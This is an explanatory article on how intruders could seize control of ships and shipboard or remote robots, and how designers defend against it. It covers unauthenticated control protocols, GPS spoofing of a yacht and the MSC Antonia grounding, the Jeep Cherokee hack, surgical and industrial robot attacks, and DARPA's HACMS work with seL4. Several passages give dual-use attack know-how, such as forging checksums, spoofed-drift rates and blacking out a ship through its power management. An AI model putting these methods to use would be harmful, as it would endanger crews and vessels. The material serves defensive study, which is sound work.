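# How intruders can take control of ships and shipboard robots, and how to design against it

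## How a ship's machines receive commands

Merchant ships depend on computers to run most of their machinery. Software holds the course, starts and stops generators, and moves water between the ballast tanks that keep the hull stable. On some ships it also keeps the vessel in place against wind and current. An outsider who reaches those computers may be able to disrupt the machinery and, in the worst case, operate it. Maritime cyber security is the study of how that can happen and how to build ships and shipboard robots so that their rightful operators keep control.

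People in the field divide a ship's computers into information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT). IT includes the ship's business computers, email, crew internet and satellite link. OT is the computers and networks that measure and move physical equipment, such as engines, rudders, valves and cranes. An intruder who enters a ship's network does not necessarily control its machinery, and the public evidence for entry is much stronger than the evidence for control. In NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties to as many as 50* (2026), for example, an unnamed US official described intruders crossing from IT to OT on commercial ships but gave no example of a machine they had commanded.

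### The machinery and the robots

The operational technology (OT) on a cargo ship falls into three groups: bridge, cargo, and propulsion and power. *Cyber Risk Management in Shipboard Operational Technology Systems* (2022), a guide from the iTrust research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, covers all three. The bridge group includes radar, satellite positioning and the electronic chart display, which usually runs on an ordinary Windows or Linux PC. The cargo group includes the systems that let one person in a control room work the pumps and monitor valve positions and tank levels, and a related system that fills and empties the ballast tanks. The propulsion and power group includes the engine governor, which regulates engine speed, the fuel system, the alarms, and the power management system, which starts and stops generators as demand for electricity changes. The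 guide counts communications as a fourth group, but it is clearer to treat the satellite terminal and shipboard Wi-Fi as IT because they also carry email and office traffic.

Some ships also carry machines that an engineer would call robots. A crane lifts and swings loads, and a winch hauls in or pays out a mooring line or tow wire; on modern equipment, a computer may regulate the speed and tension. The Singapore guide's inventory lists neither cranes nor winches, but it does describe dynamic positioning, in which a computer holds a vessel in place with its propellers and thrusters (small propellers that push the hull sideways or in any chosen direction). The computer repeatedly estimates the ship's position and heading, calculates how far each is from its target, works out a correction, and sends commands to the thrusters. Offshore support vessels and drilling platforms rely on dynamic positioning.

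Underwater vehicles may operate on a cable from a mother ship, and newer, much larger ones carry out long semi-autonomous missions in the deep sea. An uncrewed boat carries its sensors, computer, engine and rudder in one small hull, so a false command can send it off course with nobody aboard to correct it.

### One rudder order from bridge to rudder

Steering gear predates shipboard networks, and the older designs are easier to understand. Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *T.S. Patriot State Engineering Manual* describes the steering gear of a training ship that served from 1986 to 1998. A helm command went from the steering stand on the bridge to hydraulic units in the steering engine room. These units operated two pumps, which sent pressurised oil to four rams that turned the rudder. A gear train fed the rudder's position back into the mechanism so that the rudder stopped at the ordered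 angle, an arrangement called follow-up control.

Modern ships still use oil and rams to move the rudder, but electronics now carry the order. To order ten degrees of starboard rudder, the officer on watch turns the wheel or pushes a small lever called a tiller. On a long passage, the autopilot produces the order by comparing the compass heading with the planned course. How the order leaves the bridge depends on the equipment. A data sheet from Kongsberg, a Norwegian manufacturer, shows an analogue autopilot sending it as a voltage between minus 10 and plus 10 volts, positive for port and negative for starboard. *NautoSteer Advanced Steering*, a product page from the German manufacturer Anschütz, shows tillers and autopilot sharing a CAN bus, a cable on which devices exchange short digital messages.

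On a highly integrated ship, the order may also cross a network that serves the rest of the machinery. *Physics-Aware Targeted Attacks Against Maritime Industrial Control Systems* (Longo, Lupia and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical layout in which bridge consoles, navigation sensors and remote terminal units all attach to one duplicated network. Any device on this network can read messages and add its own. A remote terminal unit is a small industrial computer that connects the network to the machinery. It receives the order for ten degrees and passes it to a controller, a computer that reads sensors and sends commands to a machine.

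While it has power, the controller repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program, and sets its outputs. To steer, it compares the actual rudder angle with the ordered angle and adjusts pumps and valves so that oil drives the rams. When the sensor reads the ordered ten degrees, the controller stops the movement. The US federal rules in eCFR's *Steering Gear* require the main steering gear of a fully laden ship at full speed to swing the rudder from 35 degrees on one side to 30 degrees on the other within 28 seconds, a little over two degrees a second.

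### Access control along the path

Access control means checking who is asking (authentication) and what they may do (authorisation). At the wheel, much of the protection is physical, because an impostor would have to stand on the bridge. Anschütz also provides a take-over function that lets one steering position take command from another. The safety features on the same product page are meant to catch faults such as broken wires and corrupted data.

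Longo and colleagues point out that the two protocols common on board, NMEA 0183 for navigation equipment and Modbus for machinery, have no built-in authentication or encryption. An NMEA message ends with a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which lets the receiver detect a garbled message. Any device can calculate a correct checksum, so it doesn't identify the sender. When a controller receives a well-formed order for ten degrees of rudder, nothing in the protocol shows whether the order came from the officer, the autopilot or an intruder's laptop. *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (Longo, Russo and colleagues, 2022) attributes this weakness to protocols that treat everything on the navigation network as trustworthy.

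The rules in the eCFR require steering gear to be independent of all other shipboard systems, with exceptions for the switchboards that power it, for autopilots and similar navigational equipment, and for propulsion machinery on ships that combine propulsion with steering. The autopilot exception is sensible, but it also legally allows a digital command to reach the rudder. Designers have begun to segment networks, dividing them into zones with restricted, checked connections between them. Longo and colleagues found that these restrictions stay loose around steering because the consoles need the ship's roll, pitch and heave from the navigation systems as well as data from the machinery.

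### Connections to the outside

None of this would matter much to a distant intruder if the network ended at the hull. Three kinds of connection carry it further.

Satellite links are the most obvious route for commands to reach a ship's machines. The terminal that gives the crew internet access is a computer with a management page, and iTrust, SUTD lists outdated software and unencrypted management sessions among its common weaknesses. Where the ship's IT and OT networks join, for maintenance or monitoring, an intruder who controls the terminal or an office PC can move towards the machinery. One supplier may serve many ships, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn in *Maritime Cybersecurity* that an attack on a satellite provider could affect a whole fleet or several fleets at once.

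Equipment makers also want a connection to the ship, so that their engineers can diagnose faults remotely. Andrew Tierney of Pen Test Partners, a British firm that tests ships' security for their owners, writes in *Cyber threats to shipping explained* (2024) that he commonly finds these connections on dynamic positioning systems and on the safety management systems of large cruise ships. Most run through well-designed gateways that the vendor installed for the purpose, but some go straight into the ship's core network.

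USB drives can carry files to equipment that has no network connection. Charts need regular updates, which the crew may load from a USB drive, a disc, an email attachment or a download. A chart computer with no internet link still receives files from a machine that has one, so being offline does not fully protect it.

### Controller, safety system and local control

A controller directs a machine from moment to moment. A safety system stops the machine or brings it to a safe state when a limit is passed, whatever the controller commands. For example, a ship's steering gear could be damaged if its rams drove the rudder hard against its mechanical stops, so the rules in the eCFR require a means of cutting the power before the rudder reaches the stops, normally limit switches. The rules place these switches on the rudder stock or the gear itself, outside the control system, so a false order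 from the controller cannot override them.

Limit switches protect the steering gear only from orders that would damage it. They won't stop the rudder from going to 30 degrees at the wrong moment in a channel, because 30 degrees is a normal angle.

The crew needs local control, which means operating a machine by hand at the machine itself, bypassing the network. On ships of 500 gross tons or more, the US rules require controls in the steering-gear compartment that still work when the bridge controls have failed. A switch in the compartment must disconnect the control system from the steering gear, and another on the bridge must completely disconnect the autopilot. The rudder-angle indicator must also be independent of the control system, so a compromised controller cannot easily falsify its reading.

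Using local control takes people and time. In a course text from SAMK, a Finnish university of applied sciences, the crew tests communication with the bridge, compares compass readings, and asks the bridge to switch off follow-up steering before starting a pump from the box beside the gear. On the *Patriot State*, according to Massachusetts Maritime Academy, the crew could use a wheel in the steering engine room as a backup and, if that failed, a hand pump. Tierney estimates that the walk to the stern of a large container ship may be 200 metres, possibly in the dark. Anschütz offers a quicker option, a tiller on a separate circuit that switches a control voltage to the steering gear with no further electronics in between.

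### Five levels of compromise

News reports often use "hacked" for anything from a stolen password to a runaway engine. Five levels of rising severity keep the cases apart.

1. **Entry to IT.** An intruder gets in through the satellite terminal and reads the captain's email.
2. **Reach into OT.** From the same foothold the intruder can connect to the network that carries engine and rudder data.
3. **Ability to command.** A ballast pump's controller would accept a "start" order from the intruder, who has not yet sent one.
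4. **Physical effect.** The intruder shuts down a generator and the lights go out, but the engineers restart it by hand.
5. **Takeover.** The intruder holds the rudder where he wants it, and neither the bridge switches nor the crew at the stern can get it back.

An outsider has taken over a machine when they can keep making it do what they choose and its rightful operator cannot stop them. A brief or reversible effect does not count as takeover.

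Most of the confusion is between the second level, reaching a ship's OT, and the third, being able to command it. Bloomberg's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* cites officials who saw evidence of access to a supertanker's propulsion system in 2026, but it was unclear what the hackers could have controlled. Research can demonstrate command without showing how an intruder would gain access. Longo and colleagues showed that malicious software could manipulate a simulated ship's steering gear, but they assumed the software was already on a computer with access to the steering system's terminal unit. Their result is good evidence that the last stretch of the path is weak, but it is little help in judging how hard it is to get there.

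An intruder also doesn't have to pass through every level. In *A Cyber-HIL for Investigating Control Systems in Ship Cyber Physical Systems* (2023), researchers flooded the control network of a laboratory ship power system with traffic. Control messages arrived late and fewer got through. Such a flood can interfere with machinery even if the attacker doesn't know how to command it.

### Why disruption is easier than steering

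Tierney thinks it incredibly unlikely that an intruder could steer a large container ship remotely. The intruder would have to control both the rudder and the engine for long enough to matter, while the crew on the bridge could see where the ship was going. On every container ship that his firm examined in detail, a physical switch could disconnect the autopilot, which would be off anyway during close manoeuvring. He says propulsion control very rarely has a network connection. Ships also differ, so knowledge of one vessel's equipment may be of little use on another. This is an experienced tester's judgement rather than a survey of the world fleet, but his reasons are specific enough for a designer to check against a particular ship.

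Cutting the power is much easier for an intruder. The main engine depends on electric pumps for its fuel, oil and cooling, and the rudder's hydraulics also need electricity, so a single power failure can disable both propulsion and steering. The power management system that runs the generators is often connected to a network. Tierney considers it entirely viable for an attacker to black out a ship through this system, perhaps repeatedly, and to slow the recovery by altering how the system works or by disabling the engineers' screens.

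An emergency generator should restore steering within 45 seconds, and Tierney has never seen one with a network connection. Propulsion takes longer to return. Losing power is a nuisance in mid-ocean, but a ship passing under a bridge at 10 knots travels about 230 metres in those 45 seconds and could hit a pier. If the automatic restart fails, engineers have to start generators and close circuit breakers by hand, which takes minutes.

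Accidents show how dangerous it can be for a ship to lose the ability to manoeuvre, even when no intruder is involved. In 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all its running generators in heavy weather and came perilously close to land before helicopters lifted off many of the passengers. NewsBreak's opinion piece *The Coast Guard offers a model for defending U.S. critical infrastructure* cites the container ship *Dali*, which brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024, as an example of this danger.

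The reassuring part of this argument is weaker for vessels with dynamic positioning. A single joystick or computer coordinates all their thrusters, and in the most common layout the positioning console, the power management system and everything else share one network. Tierney believes that an attacker on that network could take full control of the vessel. Each thruster has manual controls, but the crew might be unable to hold position with them in even a mild sea. The law requires these ships to undergo a failure analysis, which tests whether the vessel can survive the loss of any one component. As of 2024 that analysis did not cover attackers, who might never trigger a failure because they could send the same commands the crew sends every day.

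## Up to 2017: trusted networks and the first demonstrated takeovers

The engineers who designed ships' control networks had little reason to make the equipment check who sent a command. The cable from the bridge to the steering gear stayed inside the hull, so anyone who could send a message over it had already boarded the ship and got past the crew. The designers therefore assumed that anyone on the network was authorized to give commands.

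*Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, a study that uses industrial robots as its example, describes factory devices that also treat the components and networks around them as trusted. Owners have since connected such devices to other networks and cannot quickly replace them.

### Checksums and forged messages

Like NMEA 0183 and Modbus, CAN has no way to verify which device sent a message. An NMEA 0183 message starts with letters that identify a type of equipment, such as GP for a GPS receiver, but any device can transmit those letters. A Modbus request on a serial cable includes the address of the device that should act on it, but not the address of the device that sent it. CAN broadcasts every message to all devices on the cable, and the number at the start of each message identifies its content, such as engine speed, not its sender. A 2015 article from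 USENIX, an association of computing researchers, explains that CAN's designers wanted reliable, real-time delivery between the parts of a vehicle. Elevators and medical devices now use CAN too.

All three protocols include a check against garbled messages. Suppose the bridge orders 10 degrees of rudder and sends each digit as four bits: 0001 for the 1 and 0000 for the 0. The sender combines the two groups with XOR, which compares them bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. The sender attaches the result, 0001, to the order as a checksum. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the order if its result differs from the checksum.

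| Case | Order received | Checksum received | Receiver's own result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine order | 0001 0000 (10 degrees) | 0001 | 0001 | Accepts |
| Noise flips one bit | 0011 0000 (30 degrees) | 0001 | 0011 | Discards |
| Forged order | 0011 0000 (30 degrees) | 0011 | 0011 | Accepts |

If noise changes an order to 30 degrees, the old checksum no longer matches and the receiver detects the error. But a forger who wants 30 degrees can calculate the correct checksum for that order and attach it, just as a legitimate sender would. NMEA 0183 applies this method to whole characters. CAN and serial Modbus use longer checks that catch more kinds of noise, but their formulas are also public, so a forger can calculate them too.

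A message authentication code closes this gap. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender uses it to calculate a short tag from each message. Anyone without the key has to guess the tag. A 64-bit tag has 2^64 possible values, so a blind guess matches with probability 2^-64. A device trying a thousand tags a second would need about 585 million years to try them all.

Adding tags to old equipment is awkward. A classic CAN message holds at most 64 bits of data, so a 64-bit tag would leave no room for the order. A tag also proves only that the sender has the key, so an intruder who controls the autopilot's computer can send orders with valid tags. An intruder could also record a genuine message and resend it later, so commands need proof that they are new, and the keys need careful handling.

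### Stuxnet and isolated networks

Many owners relied on isolation, reasoning that a control network with no outside connection needed no checks inside. That argument became very hard to defend in 2010, when security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that could spread on USB drives and so reach computers with no internet link. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) describe it as a worm for attacking programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery in factories and on many ships, and say it was blamed for ruining a significant part of Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

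Stuxnet also hid its effects by showing operators normal readings while it changed how the centrifuges ran. The operators monitored the centrifuges through the same system that the intruders had altered, so they had no reason to intervene.

A ship's engineers are in a similar position if every gauge in the control room shows readings from the controller. The US rules require an independent rudder-angle indicator, which guards against this kind of deception.

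Stuxnet is weaker evidence of how easily someone could do the same to a ship. Its makers knew their target's equipment in great detail, and Tierney observed that ships differ from one another, which would make that knowledge hard to gather for a whole fleet.

### False positions and the yacht test

Satellite positioning also lacks authentication, and an attacker can exploit this without entering the ship's network. Civil GPS signals are unencrypted and their format is public, so a nearby transmitter can imitate the satellites. Spoofing means broadcasting these counterfeit signals to give a receiver a false position. Jamming drowns out the real signals, and is easier to notice than spoofing because it usually leaves the receiver with no position.

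*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys, 2017) explains how a false GPS position can make a ship change course. An ordinary autopilot holds a compass heading and doesn't use GPS directly. But a track-keeping system often gives it the heading to hold, comparing the GPS position with the planned line and adjusting the heading to bring the ship back to that line.

Let *e* be the ship's true distance from its planned track and *m* the false offset the attacker introduces. The receiver then reports a distance of *e* − *m*. The track-keeping system steers until the reported distance is zero, which happens when *e* = *m*. The ship is then as far off its planned track as the attacker wants, while the display shows it on track.

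The attacker must make *m* grow slowly enough for the ship to follow and for the crew to mistake it for a current. The attacker also has to know the ship's position and intended line. Bhatti and Humphreys don't think this is difficult, because radar gives the ship's position and most routes consist of straight legs.

Humphreys' team at the University of Texas at Austin tried the method in June 2013 on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht. According to MarineLink's *GPS Spoofing and the Potential Perils to Ships at Sea*, the researchers boarded in Monaco with the owner's permission and began transmitting about 30 miles off southern Italy. Their device received genuine GPS signals through an antenna on the upper aft deck and sent counterfeit ones towards the yacht's own antennas above the bridge.

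The captain had to keep the yacht's displayed position within 200 metres of a set line. He made the corrections himself, so the test did not show an autopilot being fooled. The paper covers autopilots with a mathematical model and simulations, in which the same control rule can represent either an autopilot or a person at the helm.

The researchers began the attack by making the yacht's GPS show a false sideways drift of 0.5 metres a second. At the yacht's assumed speed of 15 knots, a heading change of less than four degrees cancels such a drift. Once the yacht was 200 metres off its line, the researchers raised the drift to 2 metres a second. At 700 metres they stopped increasing the offset, which left the yacht running parallel to its intended track. The captain later said that the bridge was "absolutely unaware of any difference", and Help Net Security's *Hijacking ships and planes with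 cheap GPS spoofers and laptops* adds that no alarm sounded. But the yacht's speed log was out of order, so the crew had one fewer instrument than usual to check the GPS against.

The same calculation works for a slower merchant ship. Take a speed of 10 knots, or 5.14 metres a second, and a false sideways drift of 1 metre a second. To cancel the drift, the ship must turn until its own sideways speed is also 1 metre a second:

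sin θ = 1 / 5.14, so θ ≈ 11 degrees

sideways distance after ten minutes = 1 m/s × 600 s = 600 metres

An officer would notice an eleven-degree heading correction, but a real two-knot current across the track would require the same correction. Bhatti and Humphreys treat 1 metre a second (about two knots) as roughly the fastest drift an attacker could pass off as a current. A slower drift is harder to notice but takes longer to do harm.

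### Detecting a false drift

Bhatti and Humphreys also tested whether a computer could detect the attack before the ship reached danger. Their detector predicts the ship's position from its compass heading and its speed through the water, then compares the prediction with the GPS fix. It raises an alarm if the mismatch is larger than wind and currents should produce. The threshold must be high enough to avoid constant alarms, and the paper's example settings allow one false alarm a month on average.

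The time between checks mattered a great deal. A slow drift produces too small a mismatch to stand out over a few seconds, but after an hour the ship may already have left safe water. For the yacht's 200-metre corridor, the best interval was about 250 seconds. Even at that interval, the worst attacks had roughly a 90 percent chance of pushing the ship out of the corridor before an alarm.

The researchers ran their detector on the recorded data after the voyage. It missed the slow stage of the attack but caught the fast stage before the yacht was 700 metres off course in four of the five runs, which differed only in when the checks began. The method is more promising in open water. In another of the paper's scenarios, the risk fell almost to zero if the ship could safely stray seven kilometres.

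A second GPS receiver helps little, because the counterfeit signal reaches both. Near land, comparing radar echoes from the coast and buoys with the chart works much better. But the echoes often line up poorly with the chart even when nothing is wrong, so many crews don't try the comparison or trust it.

In 1995 the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after its crew trusted a wrong position from its GPS unit. The antenna cable had come loose after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, and the unit had switched to estimating the position from heading and speed. The error grew to 31 kilometres, and the crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. Shipping companies then adopted backup GPS units and clearer warnings of signal loss, which help when a cable is disconnected but not when a counterfeit signal arrives at full strength.

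The yacht test produced a physical effect but was not a takeover, because the captain kept full command of the rudder and engine. If he had known about the attack, he could have ended it by navigating without GPS. Bhatti and Humphreys recommended receivers with two antennas, which can help show whether all the signals come from one direction. They also wrote that nobody yet sold a ready-made defence.

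### The grounding of *MSC Antonia*

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah, on 10 May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Before the grounding, its broadcast position had been jumping around. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that one broadcast placed it about 80 kilometres inland. Ships broadcast their identity, course and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). AIS normally uses the position calculated by the ship's GPS receiver, so if that receiver is spoofed, AIS broadcasts the false position.

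Two ship-tracking companies blamed interference within days. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reported Windward's view that spoofing was the likely cause. Two days later, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reported Pole Star Global's firmer conclusion that interference caused the grounding. Pole Star called the interference jamming but described fake signals that gave the crew inaccurate positions, which is spoofing.

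The best evidence of spoofing in the area came later. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched AIS records from late November 2024 to early February 2025, covering more than 367,000 vessels. They found 31 places where many ships made physically impossible movements at the same time, and at least 22 of these showed strong evidence of spoofing.

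One was in the Red Sea near Port Sudan, where the bulk carrier *Charmous* appeared to jump onto a perfectly straight track leading away from the coast on 21 January 2025. At least 11 vessels nearby showed the same displacement. The false tracks in this area lay on the same latitude as the one that *MSC Antonia* broadcast before grounding in May, matching to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre. Such a close match is hard to explain by chance and suggests that the same source was still operating or had started again.

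It is less certain that spoofing caused the grounding. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed it. The shipowners' association BIMCO writes only that a container ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing in the Red Sea that month. AIS records show the position the receiver calculated, but not which instruments the officers were relying on when the ship hit the shoal. Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge that the records also cannot identify the spoofing transmitter or its owner. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), another study of AIS data, gives the same warning about attribution.

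Unlike the signal in the yacht test, the Red Sea signal displaced many ships onto similar false lines, so *MSC Antonia* looks more like a ship caught in regional interference than one that somebody deliberately steered onto a shoal. The survey by Raymaker and colleagues would miss an attack like the one on the yacht, because it sets aside anomalies that affect a single ship and its position check ignores displacements under five kilometres, while the yacht ended up only 700 metres off.

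MSCIO's *ATALANTA WEEKLY REPORT* (2025), a bulletin for merchant ships from an EU naval information centre, suggested that ships in affected waters consider non-electronic navigation.

### The Jeep Cherokee

The yacht experiment deceived the person at the helm, whereas experiments on cars gave researchers direct control of the machinery. From 2010, several teams showed that they could inject messages into a car's CAN bus and affect its physical systems. Critics replied that an attacker would first need to get close to the car, and shipowners might similarly object that an attacker would need to come aboard.

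Valasek and Miller (2015) set out to answer that objection in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, using an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They got in through Uconnect, the car's touch-screen entertainment system. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, some Uconnect units appeared to have services listening on the Sprint mobile network. An attacker needed access to that network but did not need to be near the car.

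The researchers could reach other systems in the Jeep through its entertainment system. During a test drive for *Wired* magazine, they cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. The driver could not prevent the loss of the brakes, so the demonstration came close to a takeover of that one function.

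Valasek and Miller claimed physical control of only "some aspects" of the Jeep, and CERT/CC noted that the car's safety systems reduced the danger without removing it. Researchers had controlled cars remotely before. CERT/CC cites successful experiments in a paper published in 2011, but the live demonstration of the Jeep on a road attracted far more attention.

The entertainment system had a connection to the outside world and a path to the car's machinery, so a flaw in it gave intruders a route to the brakes. This matters to ship designers because a satellite terminal or crew Wi-Fi router can occupy the same position on a badly segmented ship. Message tags would have made it harder for an outsider on the bus to forge messages, but the stronger remedy is to give the entertainment system no way to send brake commands.

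Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's manufacturer, recalled 1.4 million vehicles, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015). In March 2016 the US government described the research in a public warning, IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, and told drivers that such flaws could expose a vehicle's control network.

### The surgical robot and its emergency stop

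Unlike a driver, who sits in the car, the operator of a remote machine may have only a network link to it. In a University of Washington experiment, Bonaci and colleagues tested what happens when an intruder gets into the middle of that link.

The researchers tested the Raven II, a research robot with two surgical arms that a surgeon operates from a console. They connected the console and robot through a network hub and added an attacking computer to the same network. Twenty engineering students used the robot to move rubber blocks between pegs, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons. The researchers assumed that the attacker already had access to the link between console and robot.

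Some of the attacks required no understanding of the messages. When the attacking computer delivered commands in the wrong order, the robot skipped the late ones and its arms moved jerkily. When it randomly dropped 55 percent of the messages, the robot still worked but had trouble grasping the blocks. At 90 percent, it was almost unusable for small, precise movements.

Delays had a large effect too. One participant finished the task in 40 seconds without interference but needed 361 seconds when messages arrived between 100 and 500 milliseconds late, and 632 seconds with delays of 300 to 700 milliseconds. The paper gives these times for only three people, one of whom was faster with the longer delay. The figures are therefore better evidence that delay disrupts control than of the size of the effect.

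An intruder could also alter the robot's feedback to the surgeon, such as the video or the sense of touch. Like the yacht captain, the surgeon would then respond reasonably to false information, and that response could injure the patient. Bonaci and colleagues thought this attack would be harder to carry out, because the robot sends back so much data, but also harder to detect.

In the most serious attacks, the researchers made the robot ignore the surgeon's commands and carry out different ones. These attacks met the definition of takeover while they lasted, although the researchers ran them in a laboratory with the attacker's computer already in position.

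The robot's emergency stop exists to protect the patient and people nearby when something fails, but Bonaci and colleagues found that an attacker could abuse it to interrupt an operation with a single message. An intruder who could not control the arms might still prevent the surgeon from using them.

Designers have to keep the stop, but limit who can trigger it remotely and make sure that the machine stops in a safe condition. A winch may be safe when it stops and its brake holds, but an engine stop that outsiders can trigger is particularly dangerous because the ship could lose propulsion in a narrow channel.

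Bonaci and colleagues also tried existing security tools on the robot's link and found that they did not noticeably slow it or make it harder to use. Earlier researchers had proposed Transport Layer Security, the encryption and authentication that protects ordinary websites. Such tools can stop an outsider from forging or altering a command, but an intruder in the middle can still delay or drop traffic he cannot read.

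### The industrial robot controller

An intruder who gets inside the controller doesn't need to forge messages to it. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, from the Polytechnic University of Milan and the security company Trend Micro, studied this case with a factory robot in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017).

Such a robot is a mechanical arm with several joints. An operator sends it high-level commands over a network, often from a hand-held unit called a teach pendant. The controller translates each command into detailed instructions for the parts of the arm, so every movement depends on the controller.

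Quarta and colleagues started from the premise that a robot must sense its surroundings precisely, carry out its control program correctly, and keep people safe. They showed by experiment that an attacker could use software flaws to break all three requirements. On a deck crane, the equivalent failures might be a false reading of the hook's height, a swing that goes further than the operator ordered, or a movement while someone stands under the load. A message tag from the operator would prevent none of these failures, because the controller would receive the genuine command intact and then do something else.

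Trend Micro's *Rogue Robots* (2017), a companion report for a wider audience, found fairly ordinary flaws in industrial robots. Their software was outdated, including operating systems and libraries with known kinds of weakness. The report described five classes of attack that an intruder could carry out after exploiting one of these flaws. This is good evidence of what an attacker could do from inside the controller, but how often an outsider could get that far depends on the factory's network.

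The researchers told manufacturers about the problems before publishing the technical details. Trend Micro singled out ABB Robotics for welcoming the suggestions and immediately starting work on a response for its current product line. Robots already in service were harder to deal with because their owners could not quickly replace them. Shipowners face the same difficulty with controllers that may stay aboard for decades.

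## 2012 to 2017: vehicles built to keep control after one computer is compromised

Message tags do not protect a machine from an intruder who is already inside one of its computers. From 2012 to 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA funded a programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), that tried to build vehicles that would stay under their operators' control even after such an intrusion. HACMS worked on aircraft and ground vehicles rather than ships, but at first its aircraft had the same weakness as the Jeep, because an intruder could reach the controls through a minor component.

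### Two aircraft that outsiders could take over

The HACMS air team experimented on a hobby quadcopter and then applied its methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about ten metres long that can fly itself or carry pilots. The Little Bird has two main computers. The flight computer keeps the aircraft stable and moves its controls, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and manages a camera. The team later gave the quadcopter the same layout.

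*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the programme's assumed attacker as someone with no physical access to the vehicle but complete knowledge of its design and source code. DARPA hired professional testers, known as a red team, to play this part. Before the redesign, the testers had six weeks with the vehicles and all their documents. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the aircraft themselves. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer had worried more about making sure someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

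*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the testers also compromised the Little Bird helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article on the redesign, the testers could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere they chose.

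The researchers first tried to shut out remote attackers. They rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a programming language that prevents common memory errors, such as storing a message in a space too small for it, which overwrites other data. Intruders often use such errors to run their own instructions. The researchers also proved that the new software drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication. The red team spent another six weeks on this version, again with the source code, and found no way to break in by radio.

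### seL4 and the isolation of partitions

Few manufacturers can rewrite all the software on a vehicle, so the researchers deliberately included unverified software in the next version of the quadcopter. It ran a camera application on Linux, an ordinary operating system, and the researchers relied on a program called seL4 to contain both.

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which decides what memory and devices every other program may use. An intruder who controls the kernel controls the whole computer. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that it keeps only the functions that need this privilege and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. It has about 10,000 lines of code.

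Designers using seL4 divide their software into partitions, each with its own memory. A program can affect something outside its partition only if it holds a capability, a token that grants specific rights over one object. On an uncrewed boat, the camera software might hold a capability to report obstacles to the navigation software. Without a capability for the rudder, it cannot send orders to the rudder, even if an intruder has replaced all its code.

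The quadcopter's camera software could pass only the outlines of detected objects to the rest of the system. The keys for the radio link were stored in a separate partition that Linux could not read.

This is segmentation applied to the programs inside a single computer rather than to the machines on a network.

### Attacks from inside the aircraft

To test the partitions, DARPA gave the red team administrator rights over Linux on both aircraft, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The testers could run any code there, but after six weeks they had not escaped the partition or disrupted either aircraft's operation. When they attacked the quadcopter from inside the partition during a flight, they destroyed the camera application, but the flight-critical functions kept working.

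Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the air team's final report, describes an April 2017 demonstration in which the team flew the quadcopter with two versions of its software. In both flights, the attackers entered Linux through the camera's insecure Wi-Fi. The insecure version had a flaw that let them read and change memory outside the Linux partition, so they replaced the radio link's encryption keys with their own. The rightful operator lost contact, and the attackers landed the aircraft in "hostile territory". On the secure version, they found only blank memory where the keys had been in the insecure version. They then crashed Linux by running a program that endlessly copied itself, but the operator kept control and restarted Linux by radio within seconds.

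The demonstration was a staged comparison, so the red team's open-ended search is better evidence of the design's strength. But the demonstration shows that encrypting the command link, as both versions did, was useless once an intruder could change the keys.

The attacks on the Little Bird took place in flight on 9 February 2017. One used a compromised maintenance device in a USB socket to try to spread a virus through the mission computer. The other used malicious camera software to try to change the route and send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Cofer and colleagues report that the new software stopped both.

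As Rockwell Collins explains, the safety pilot on this flight could disable the autonomous system and fly the helicopter by hand, which kept the flight safe whatever the mission computer did. The risk was therefore smaller than DARPA's own account, *HACMS*, suggests. It presents the flight as a sign of extraordinary confidence because the team was willing to risk the lives of two test pilots. An uncrewed boat has no safety pilot, so its designers would need to trust the software more than the Little Bird's test flight required.

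### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof can cover every possible input, not just the selection tried in testing. seL4's developers wrote a precise description of what the kernel should do and proved that its C code never does anything else. A computer program checked every step of the proof. The developers also proved that no program can gain authority or modify data beyond what the access policy allows.

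These theorems cover only the kernel, not the rest of the vehicle. If a designer accidentally gives the camera software a capability to send rudder orders, seL4 will deliver those orders as specified. The HACMS researchers made such mistakes less likely by using tools to generate the permissions from a model of the whole system. However, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the argument from the proved parts to the security of the complete aircraft was still informal.

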